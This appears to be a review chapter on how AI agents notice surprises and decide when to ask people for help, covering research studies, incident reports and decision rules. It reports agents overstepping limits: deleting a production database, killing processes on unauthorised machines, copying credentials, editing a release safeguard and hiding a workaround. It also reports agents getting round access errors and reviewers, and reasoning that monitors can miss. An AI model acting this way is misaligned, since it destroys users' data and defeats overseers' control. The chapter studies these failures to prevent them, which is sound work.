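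### Seeing the surprise and carrying on

Language model agents often don't use surprising information, even when they see it stated plainly. In April 2026, Engländer and colleagues planted task solutions in agents' environments to test for what they call environmental curiosity, the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

The researchers used three existing sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line work such as processing data or administering a system. In SWE-Bench Verified, agents try to fix real problems reported in software projects on GitHub. In AppWorld, they do everyday chores like managing emails and calendars through simulated apps. For the first two, the researchers put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. For AppWorld, they added a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".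 The agents tried each task ten times.

An agent "discovered" the solution if the output of one of its commands showed the file or the documentation. It "interacted" with the solution if any of its commands referred to it, so opening the file counted. Both rates in the table are shares of all attempts. GLM-4.7 is an open model, and the version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning used here had extra training on command-line tasks.

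| Tasks | gpt-oss-120b: discovered / interacted | GLM-4.7: discovered / interacted | Command A Reasoning: discovered / interacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81% / 37% | 79% / 50% | 80% / 50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98% / 17% | 53% / 6% | 94% / 15% |
| AppWorld | 98% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.3% | 91% / 6% |

The planted solutions therefore raised success rates much less than they could have. With gpt-oss-120b, the success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench but only from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench. A more explicit file name didn't help. On SWE-Bench, the agent interacted with a file called "SOLUTION.sh" in 8.4% of attempts, compared with 7% when the name identified the file as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to open it first.

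Agents given more tools were less likely to use what they had found. Adding a file editor to the basic command line reduced gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate on SWE-Bench from 16.0% to 8.4% in one agent framework and from 17.4% to 11.3% in another. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing without looking around first. The editor also reduced interaction in a model that had never used it during fine-tuning, so the behavior probably came from earlier training.

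More reasoning made agents more likely to interact with a solution they had discovered, both on SWE-Bench and on the command-line tasks. Among SWE-Bench attempts that discovered the solution, the share that interacted with it rose from about 2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 18% at the highest.

The prompt also affected how often gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution on Terminal-Bench. The rate rose from 23% of attempts under a basic prompt to 29% when the model was told to explore first, and to 37% when it was also told to examine every file it found. The third prompt also gave the highest success rate on the original tasks, 44.5% against 40% for the basic prompt, so exploring helped even when there was no solution to find.

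Another prompt told the agent to compare each command's output with what it had expected and to check whether the environment had changed as anticipated. The interaction rate with this prompt was 31%, barely above the rate for telling the agent to explore. The version in the appendix also tells the agent to examine every file, which makes the result even less encouraging. Telling an agent once, at the start, to watch for surprises seems to have limited effect.

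The researchers had more effect when they inserted a reminder just after the first discovery, asking whether anything the agent had observed might be relevant. Interaction rose from 37% to 53%. It reached 95% when they told the agent outright to find and run the file, so these agents could use the information once something directed their attention to it. The reminder relied on the researchers knowing exactly when the discovery happened, which nobody would know in ordinary use. But a program that compared each output with a written prediction could perhaps send a similar reminder whenever the two differed sharply.

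Engländer and colleagues also compared two versions of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld, one trained on a broad range of command-line tasks and the other on AppWorld's own training tasks. The narrowly trained version succeeded more often on a single attempt, at 44% against 35%. But it interacted with the planted solution at least once in ten attempts on 27% of tasks, against 41.5% for the broadly trained version. The broadly trained version also solved slightly more tasks when given ten attempts. Training on similar tasks doesn't always reduce interaction with planted solutions. On SWE-Bench, a version trained on software repairs interacted with 21.5% of them, against 14.8% for the version trained on command-line work.

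The researchers attribute this to agents learning from successful runs in which the tools return roughly what the plan required, so the agents get little practice handling observations that contradict their expectations. The researchers tried to provide this practice by selecting runs with curious first moves, by removing files partway through a task and putting them back, and by inserting bad turns that the agent had to recover from. None of these methods increased interaction.

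An agent may ignore a file labelled "solution" out of honesty, like a student who finds the answer key and leaves it closed, or because it suspects a trap. To partly test these explanations, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify every attempt in which an agent discovered the solution but left it untouched, based on what the agent wrote in the three turns after the discovery. A manual check of 50 classifications found the supporting evidence correct in all of them.

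When agents ignored a solution, they never wrote that they suspected a trap. They said they preferred their own approach in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. Usually they never mentioned the solution, which was true of 50% of the ignored solutions for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench and more than 96% for both models on SWE-Bench. Most of the remaining agents mentioned it only in passing, like one that listed "solution" among the available apps and then opened the phone app.

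The classification had no category for refusing to cheat. An agent that wrote "using this would be cheating" would probably have been counted as preferring its own approach, so openly stated objections to cheating account for about 5% of cases at most. Unstated objections are harder to rule out. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution without acting on it in 45% of the ignored cases, and in some of these it may have been holding back without saying so. However, agents used the solution more often when they reasoned longer, which would be unexpected if they were deliberately holding back. Honesty and caution seem to be poor explanations for the SWE-Bench and AppWorld results, but they could account for some of the Terminal-Bench results.

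The experiment also left out telling someone about the file and asking whether to use it, which would often be the best response in real work. The prompts told the agents to finish "without ever asking the user for clarification or help" and to end with only the word "DONE". So we know how often these agents acted on a surprise, but not how often they would have asked about one. The agents also used open models from 2025, and current agents may be more attentive.

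### Noticing the conflict and working around it

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

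The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* summarises Crane's account. The agent hit a credential mismatch: its login details did not match what the system required. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway storage volume that contained the live data and recent backups. It used a token, a string that works like a password, which it had found. The company had not realised that this token allowed deletions. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

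If this account is right, the agent noticed the conflict but responded to it badly. A credential mismatch is a good reason to stop, since it may mean the agent is in the wrong place or lacks permission to be there. Asking would have taken a few minutes. Other parts of the system failed too. The token allowed far more than anyone intended, and one request could destroy the backups along with the data.

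The evidence is weaker than the amount of coverage suggests. The press reports are based on Crane's post, and The Verge warns that some details come from the chatbot itself. When asked to explain what it had done, the agent wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. A language model can write a confession even if it doesn't describe what led to the action, so this is poor evidence that the agent knew it was breaking those rules at the time. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), adds no clear independent evidence. Its AI-generated summary attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task.

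Better documented cases appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied a family of models in July. OpenAI had monitored its employees' use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of these models, as a coding agent. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the report. The agent looked in one part of the system and could not find them. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped after the user objected, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

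The instruction in this case was complete, and the agent had a clear sign of a problem when the named machines were missing. It could have run a read-only search for them elsewhere in the system or asked the user for the right names. Instead, it substituted other machines and finished a task that resembled the one the user had set.

In another case, a job could not read its files in cloud storage. GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials on one machine, copied what it found to another and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised moving credentials. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and to reading instructions too permissively, treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

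These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. To compare models, OpenAI had each one continue earlier conversations from OpenAI employees' coding work, with simulated tools, and used a monitor to grade the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, although OpenAI calls the absolute rates low.

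OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and has seen stronger effects when the instructions emphasise persistence. With the planted solutions, more reasoning made agents more likely to act on what they found, but an agent that reasons longer and persists more may also find more ways around an obstacle.

A separate test in the same report put unexpected user changes in an agent's workspace and checked whether the agent overwrote them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, both models' scores fell to 0.44.

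Agents can also take destructive actions by mistake, without working around a conflict. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes "a handful" of cases in which the model wiped a user's home directory after making an error while trying to change a setting for temporary files. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. If so, the agent had no conflict to recognise before it ran the command, and a trigger based on surprise would have fired only after the files were gone. Limits on what the agent can delete would help more in such cases.

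### Figures from later models

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several new tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to work around a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked an off-limits service during a hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
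| Took a destructive action in simulated office work | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Made an unauthorised transaction in simulated office work | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Flags at level 3 or above in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The test with warnings most closely matches the failure described here. Each run begins just after the agent has met a barrier that it should respect, such as an "access denied" error. At its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in almost two thirds of runs. These were mostly low-stakes situations, without the outside controls that might have stopped the agent in practice. OpenAI built this test and the one with the automated reviewer after GPT-6 Astra had finished training, so the improvement can't come from training on them.

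The office tests deliberately used ambiguous instructions and items that were easy to confuse. The rates in the table are for agents without a confirmation policy, which is a written list of actions that need the user's approval. Adding a policy made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that was worse at judging for itself when to ask. Its overall rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and it took no destructive actions with the policy in place. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

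The hacking exercise gave agents extremely hard problems and put a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that they had no permission to attack. Taking this shortcut counted as a failure, whereas Engländer and colleagues counted using a planted solution as a success. Their agents only had to open a file in their own directory, while agents in the hacking exercise had to break into the service. Still, a model that has learned to leave shortcuts alone could behave well and score badly on the test by Engländer and colleagues. A fairer test of attention would record noticing the shortcut separately from taking it.

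GPT-6 Astra still worked around some restrictions in simulated tasks. In one, a user asked it to add fake users to a workspace for testing. When the normal route rejected the request, the agent used an administrator's connection to write the fake users directly into the database. In another, it found a safeguard that allowed releases only from the main branch of the code, and edited the release script to permit an exception. It also received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, though fewer overall.

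The lower number of flags in the coding tasks may overstate the improvement. The monitor judges a model partly by its written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's, so the monitor may have missed some misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra also mentioned the possibility of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and may have behaved better as a result. But when tasks in which either model showed signs of this awareness were excluded, GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer level 3 flags, about the same gap as before. The tests with warnings and refusals measure what the agent does, so they are less affected by what its reasoning leaves out.

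Progress has also been unsteady. Later in September, OpenAI held back the next Astra model. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a newer generation, so the September figures no longer describe its latest models.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the model as the company's best aligned so far by essentially every available measure. It also reports "rare, highly-capable reckless actions", and one of its case studies is about covering up a way around a permission limit. Hiding a workaround is worse than the workaround itself because it keeps the user from objecting the way the owner of the virtual machines did.

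An agent that asks for permission may still go ahead without waiting for a real answer. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, the agent went beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the rules more explicitly excluded internet use, this fell to 2 of 500. In a set of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, the agent's reasoning considered the scope every time. According to OpenAI, the institute found that the agent tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognising them as automated. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the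 institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its choices.

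## Deciding when a conflict is worth a question

A question takes up someone's time, and a wrong action can take up far more. An agent that can estimate both can work out when to ask. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to get estimates that are accurate enough to use in it.

### The cost rule

Suppose a question costs c, a wrong action costs w and a right action costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p)w on average, while asking always costs c. Asking is therefore cheaper when c < (1 − p)w, which rearranges to

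p < 1 − c/w

In the database example, suppose a question takes 10 minutes of the developer's time and wrongly deleting live orders causes 600 minutes of repairs. The threshold is then 1 − 10/600, or about 0.983. Before the agent opens the table, it assigns "test" a probability of 0.99. The expected repair time from deleting is 6 minutes, so the agent should delete the table without asking. After it sees the orders, the probability falls to 0.553 and the expected repair time rises to 268 minutes, so it should ask.

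The rule also works for the more confident agent, which started with a probability of 0.999 that it was not in the live shop and registered only 0.4 bits of Bayesian surprise at the same orders. After seeing them, that agent still gives a 7% chance to being in the live shop. At that probability, the expected repair time is about 44 minutes, so it should ask too.

The threshold depends heavily on w, which is usually a guess. The estimate of ten hours of repairs assumes that someone has a backup. If the orders were permanently lost, and that loss were equivalent to 60,000 minutes, the threshold would be about 0.9998, and the agent should ask or run a read-only check even if it has seen nothing odd.

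The rule also compares asking only with deleting, but the agent could leave the table alone. If that is safe, the agent has much less reason to interrupt anyone. Suppose leaving the table alone loses 30 minutes if the database was the test one after all, because the tests start late, and no time if it was the live shop. The average loss is then about 17 minutes, so asking saves only 7 minutes. If the late start loses 15 minutes instead of 30, the question isn't worth asking.

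### What the rule takes for granted

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that actions the agent rates at 90% are right 90% of the time. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that the threshold above minimises expected loss under this condition, and that an agent that overrates itself by a fixed amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount. If the database agent overrates itself by two percentage points, it will act when its true chance of being right is 0.963, which loses 22 minutes on average, while a question takes 10. Real gaps can be much larger. With the 55-point gap that Kaddour and colleagues measured for Gemini 3 Pro, the database agent would not ask until its true chance fell below about 43%.

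The rule also assumes that the mentor is always right. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies agents that remember their users' preferences, drops this assumption. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss from always asking is the loss from the question itself plus the error rate of the answers. Suppose the developer gives the wrong answer 2% of the time and the agent always follows it. Asking then loses 10 + 0.02 × 600 = 22 minutes on average, and the threshold drops to 0.963.

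The threshold also assumes that waiting for an answer doesn't delay the team. If the developer is at lunch and the team loses another 50 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.9. The agent should still ask about the orders but settle many smaller doubts itself.

Finally, the rule assumes that the answer will settle the matter. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version. For each possible question, the agent estimates how much better its best action would turn out after hearing the answer than it would now. It asks the question with the largest expected improvement if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. A question has no value if its answer would not change the agent's action, even when the agent is very unsure.

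In their system, a language model assigns probabilities to the user's possible goals, simulates replies to several questions, and re-estimates the probabilities after each reply. They compared it with simpler methods, such as asking whenever confidence fell below a fixed threshold, and tuned those methods separately for each setting. The system matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. One test mixed guessing animals, worth 1 point each, with diagnosing diseases, worth 10 each. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at the middle of five question costs, the system scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. The best fixed confidence threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.5 as the question cost rose, which is what the cost rule predicts.

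However, the system lost at the two highest penalties for asking. At the highest, it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should not do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds that an agent can also learn by acting, because the user may correct a wrong action. This is reasonable when a mistake is easy to correct, such as bringing someone the wrong cup, but not when it could do serious harm, such as changing the wrong database. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses the same reasoning to grade agents. A solver computes the value of each fact that only a person knows, based on the regret that could result if the fact stayed unknown, so nobody has to judge whether a question was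 worth asking.

### Where language models draw the line

In April 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju reported the thresholds at which eight language models escalate a decision to a person instead of acting on their own prediction. The models predicted real decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, a lender would approve a loan, or readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic. A hint gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. Each model then chose whether to act or escalate. By comparing cases with different accuracies, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

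These implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure above 100% comes from extending a fitted line and means the model would usually escalate even when it was certain to be right. A model's size and family did not predict its threshold. For example, GPT-5-nano, a smaller relative of GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

By the cost rule, a threshold of 53% makes sense if a mistake is about twice as bad as a question, and 91% makes sense if it is about 11 times as bad. Nobody had told the models how bad either was at this stage, so neither threshold is wrong in itself. But an agent that used GPT-5-mini's 53% threshold in the database example would delete the table slightly more often than not, because its probability of being right, 55.3%, is just above the threshold.

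The researchers then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition combinations (66%). Averaging across conditions hid some of the errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one condition and 27 points too high in another.

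Telling a model the penalties for answering wrongly and for escalating helped if the model also reasoned before deciding. In one test, the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, so the model should have answered only when it was at least 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B made the choice with the lower expected penalty 62.0% of the time with neither aid, 63.9% when told the penalties, 61.9% when it reasoned at length, and 78.8% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both.

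Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even when predicting film preferences, which it had not trained on. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure and its score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when a mistake cost four times as much as a question. The training had taught the model the arithmetic but not how often it was right. The database agent gets no hint, so it would have the same problem.

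All these tasks were yes-or-no predictions with known penalties, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. The wide spread is still a good reason to measure a model's threshold before relying on it.

### Adding the risk of failure

Designers often use surprise as a substitute for an agent's estimate of its chance of being right, because that estimate is poor. If it were accurate, the agent would not need a separate measure of surprise. But surprise can be high when the agent would manage well anyway, and it can also be low in a familiar situation where mistakes are easy.

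*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested two warning signs of failure on five robot tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The first was novelty, measured by training one network to imitate another, fixed network on familiar images. The imitation gets worse when an image is unlike anything in the training data. The second was how scattered the movements were when many possible next movements were sampled from the robot's policy. Accuracy was the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Novelty alone reached 0.67, scattered movements alone reached 0.74, and an alarm that required both reached 0.78.

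Requiring both signals caught 91% of failures and avoided false alarms in 65% of successful runs. With the same type of threshold, requiring only one caught practically every failure but avoided false alarms in just 5% of successful runs. The choice between them depends on how often runs fail and how much worse a failure is than a question. Suppose a failure is 60 times as bad, as in the database example, and help always prevents it. The more sensitive alarm is then better if more than about one run in ten would fail without help. Römer and colleagues also suggest using it where a failure could hurt someone.

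*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses situations that are familiar but still dangerous. Its example is moving a fork close to a person's mouth, which a robot may have done many times and can still get wrong. The robot hands control to a person when a situation is either novel or risky. It measures novelty as the disagreement among several copies of its policy. It measures risk as 1 minus a learned estimate of the chance of completing the task, where the estimate gives less weight to later success.

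Choosing thresholds by hand is awkward, so the user sets a budget instead, such as asking on 1% of steps. The program then sets each threshold so that only 1% of earlier situations exceeded it. Once a person has control, the robot takes it back only when its actions agree with theirs and the risk is well below the level that triggered the request. This prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth.

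The main test was threading a ring over a cylinder in simulation. After training with the full method, which used both novelty and risk to decide when to ask for help, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 49 when it had asked based on novelty alone, 49 when it had asked based on risk alone, and 57 when a supervisor had watched constantly and chosen when to step in. The full method also received the most help, with about 44 human actions per training episode, compared with 8 for novelty alone, 35 for risk alone, and 20 for the constant supervisor. Some of its advantage may come from having more examples to learn from, but the amount of help is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the robot trained on risk alone received much more help than the one trained on novelty alone and did no better.

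Ten people also supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average, compared with 5.1 for the next best method. The participants found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21, probably because the robots interrupted them less often.

### Asking when several actions are plausible

Alternatively, an agent can list the actions that might be right and ask whenever the list has more than one entry. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, which does this for robots that plan with a language model. The model writes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo corrects for this using past cases where the right option is known.

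The correction is a form of *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from past errors. Each of N past cases gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. If the designer accepts a failure rate of ε, the cut-off q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, when the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. In a new case, KnowNo keeps every option that the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

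For example, the model might have given the right option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.65, 0.52, 0.30 and 0.12 in nine past cases, with an accepted failure rate of 20%. Each case's score is one minus that probability. KnowNo sets its cutoff at the score in position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, counting from the lowest. That score is 0.70, so KnowNo keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30. Someone then tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal one 0.38, both stay on the list and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.75 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

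The list contains the right option in at least 80% of new cases, however poor the model's probabilities are. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, the system still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. For tasks with several steps, the system scores each past case by the lowest probability the model gave to a right option at any step.

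Ren and colleagues tested their method, KnowNo, on a real robot arm that sorted toy food. They aimed for 75% success and got 74%, compared with 38% without help. The robot asked for help on 58% of steps, while a simpler method with the same planning success asked on 72%. Across their experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the alternatives. The robot still relied heavily on help, asking at least once in 92% of the sorting trials.

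The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the past ones. If a database agent is calibrated on ordinary test databases, the guarantee no longer applies when the agent works on the live shop, where it is most needed. Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across jobs. If one job in a hundred involves the live shop, an agent could delete the orders in every one of those jobs and still meet the 80% guarantee. KnowNo also needs a person who answers faithfully, a text description that includes the relevant objects, and a robot that can carry out the chosen step.

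### Limiting missed help

An agent's confidence doesn't show whether anyone can help it. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, therefore focus on *missed support*, which occurs when an agent acts alone although help would have materially improved the result. Their aim is to ask as rarely as possible while keeping the missed-support error, measured only over cases where help would have mattered, below a chosen limit:

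P(agent acts alone | help would have improved the result) ≤ ε

One paper proves that the best policy is to ask only when the probability that help would improve the result is above a threshold. An agent that is completely unsure should not ask a mentor who knows no more than it does, because the answer is unlikely to improve the result.

An agent that acts alone never finds out what help would have changed. The proposed algorithm therefore sometimes asks at random, with a small probability μ, when its score falls below the threshold. If help matters in one of these cases, the algorithm lowers the threshold and asks more often. If help matters in a case above the threshold, it raises the threshold slightly. If help makes no difference, the threshold stays the same.

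This comes with a guarantee that holds wherever the cases come from, even after a shift to unfamiliar ones. The observed error stays below the limit plus a margin that shrinks slowly with experience. If the agent asks at random in 10% of low-scoring cases, the margin at 95% confidence is still more than 19.5 percentage points after 10,000 cases in which help would have mattered. In the experiments, the error settled close to its target.

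Those experiments covered medical diagnosis, questions about data tables, household planning and difficult maths problems, with three models on each. The researchers first let each model decide when to get help, then used its missed-support error as the target for the algorithm. With the best kind of score, learned from a numerical summary of the prompt, the algorithm asked for help less often than the model had in all 12 combinations of task and model. A score based only on the model's confidence was unreliable and sometimes led to far more requests for help.

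The experiments show that the algorithm can reach the same error with fewer requests, but not that it makes agents safer, because the target was the error the model already had. The method also counts every missed case equally, whether the agent deletes a company's orders or gets a maths problem wrong.

### A gate based on surprise and regret

*Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, September 2026) proposed a gate that combines surprise with an estimate of how much people would regret the agent's choice. Surprise is a yes-or-no signal that is on when an observation differs from every expected outcome by more than a preset margin. Regret is an index from 0 to 1. The gate uses thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8.

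| Regret index | Surprise | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | No | Carries on, or logs the anomaly |
| Below 0.6 | Yes | Slows down, requests more information, or notifies a person without waiting |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Yes or no | Interrupts the task or switches to a fail-safe mode |
| 0.8 or above | Yes or no | Hands over to a person or an emergency service |

High regret overrides the absence of surprise, so the gate can still act when a broken sensor reports nothing unusual. The index is

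regret = P × S / T, up to a maximum of 1

P = 0.1 × e^(0.15n), where n is the number of recent prompts to the user

S = 0.5 × response delay + 0.3 × refusal rate + 0.2 × abandonment rate

T is the user's remaining trust. It starts at 1 and falls a little after each action, faster when regret is high. In an example from elderly care, a resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medication reminder instead of the expected 5, which gives a delay of 3. With a refusal rate of 0.2 and an abandonment rate of 0.1, S is 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with trust at 0.8, the index is about 0.27. After five, with trust at 0.6, it is about 0.56.

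These ingredients measure friction between the agent and its user. Friction can be a sign of danger in elderly care, where a resident who stops responding may have fallen, but it has little to do with the damage an action would cause. The developer in the database example has not ignored any prompts or refused anything, so the index would be around 0.05 when the agent finds the orders. The gate would classify this as surprise with low regret, which allows the agent, among other responses, to notify the developer and carry on deleting. The index could be much higher for a user who ignored a string of reminders about a harmless log file.

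Almohammadi and colleagues' simulation doesn't resolve this. They ran it 100 times for 100 steps each, with friction on 70% of steps and surprise on 20%. When the surprise sensor froze, the full gate never failed silently, while a version with fixed trust did so in 34% of runs and a trigger based only on surprise did so in 96%. The full gate intervened after 4.1 steps on average, compared with 72.0 for the surprise trigger. But a surprise trigger is bound to do badly when its only sensor has stopped working. The simulation also doesn't model harmful events separately from the friction and surprise that feed the gate. It judges false alarms by the gate's own index, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't count alarms over actions that were in fact safe.

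They also tested the gate on 208 scenarios from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents with tools. They replaced the response delay with hand-chosen severity weights, such as 9.5 for cybercrime, 6.0 for fraud and 4.0 for copyright violations. If the refusal and abandonment terms are zero, a cybercrime task crosses the 0.6 threshold at the second tool call and a copyright task at about the seventh. The index reflected harm in this test only because people had set the weights by severity.

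The researchers applied the gate afterwards to recorded runs. It raised the share of harmful tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused from 84.1% to 90.9%, and the share for GPT-OSS-120B from 95.5% to 100%. Refusal rates for the other five models, all below 7% without the gate, changed by at most 0.6 points. One of these rates fell, although a gate that only blocks actions should not be able to lower refusals. For most of the models, the researchers counted refusals by looking for refusal phrases in chat replies, which probably misses some. All the scenarios were harmful, so the results don't show how often the gate would block a legitimate security task.

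### Comparing triggers across many tasks

Most of these triggers were evaluated with tests their designers chose. Danesh and colleagues made a broader comparison with YRC-Bench, a set of tasks in which a novice agent decides at every step whether to act or hand control to an expert. They compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The novice had mastered an easier version of each task and had never worked with the expert.

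Every step under the expert's control reduced the score by a fixed amount. The researchers repeated each test with six different amounts to avoid favouring a trigger that happened to suit only one. At the highest amount, leaving every step to the expert would give a score of roughly zero.

An agent that has never interacted with its expert has no obvious way to set a threshold for asking. Danesh and colleagues trained a deliberately weakened copy of the agent and had the original agent act as the copy's expert on the training tasks. They then chose the threshold that worked best in this simulation.

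No method won consistently, and even the most successful ones came first in only three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, much as it had in CoinRun. Simple confidence scores did significantly better in 10 of the 19 than Deep-SVDD, the novelty detector that Trinh and colleagues used.

As in the CoinRun experiments, the researchers trained policies directly on the test tasks for comparison. The ordinary methods did much worse than these policies in many environments, especially the video games and robot tasks. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test made little difference in most environments, but replacing the candidate policies with ones trained on the test tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19. The rehearsal was therefore good enough. The main weakness was the kind of rule these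 methods used, since a single threshold on a single score cannot express a complicated strategy for when to ask.

In 15 of the 19 environments, the specially trained policies did better when they could see the raw observation as well as the novice's internal state. An agent that has learned only to do a task may hold little usable information about when it needs help.

YRC-Bench left out environments where the rehearsal did not resemble the real test, so its results may overstate how well methods that relied on the rehearsal work. Its experts were also programs that were always available, and consulting them carried the same penalty at every step, whereas a person who gets too many questions may start to answer carelessly.

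## What can be proved about agents that defer to a mentor

KnowNo's guarantee allows the robot to fail in a fixed share of cases, which is tolerable only if no single failure does too much harm. Most guarantees in learning theory have the same weakness. Since 2019, a few researchers have proved stronger guarantees for agents that can call on a mentor, which hold even when a single mistake can be irreversible. Current agents only partly meet the assumptions behind these guarantees.

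### Why trial and error fails

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its *regret*, the reward it misses by not following some reference policy:

regret(T) = reference policy's total reward over T steps − agent's total reward over T steps

The usual goal is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like √T, the agent loses about 100 units of reward in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million, so its average loss falls from 0.01 per step to 0.001.

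Agents normally learn by trying every action often enough to find out what it does, which works only if they can recover from the bad ones. Plaut and colleagues list the ways theorists assume recovery is possible. Some theorists assume the agent is reset to its starting point at regular intervals, and others assume it can always get from any state to any other. A less obvious way is to compare the agent only with what the reference policy would do from the agent's present position. That standard doesn't penalize an agent for having deleted the live shop's orders, since no policy could do better from there.

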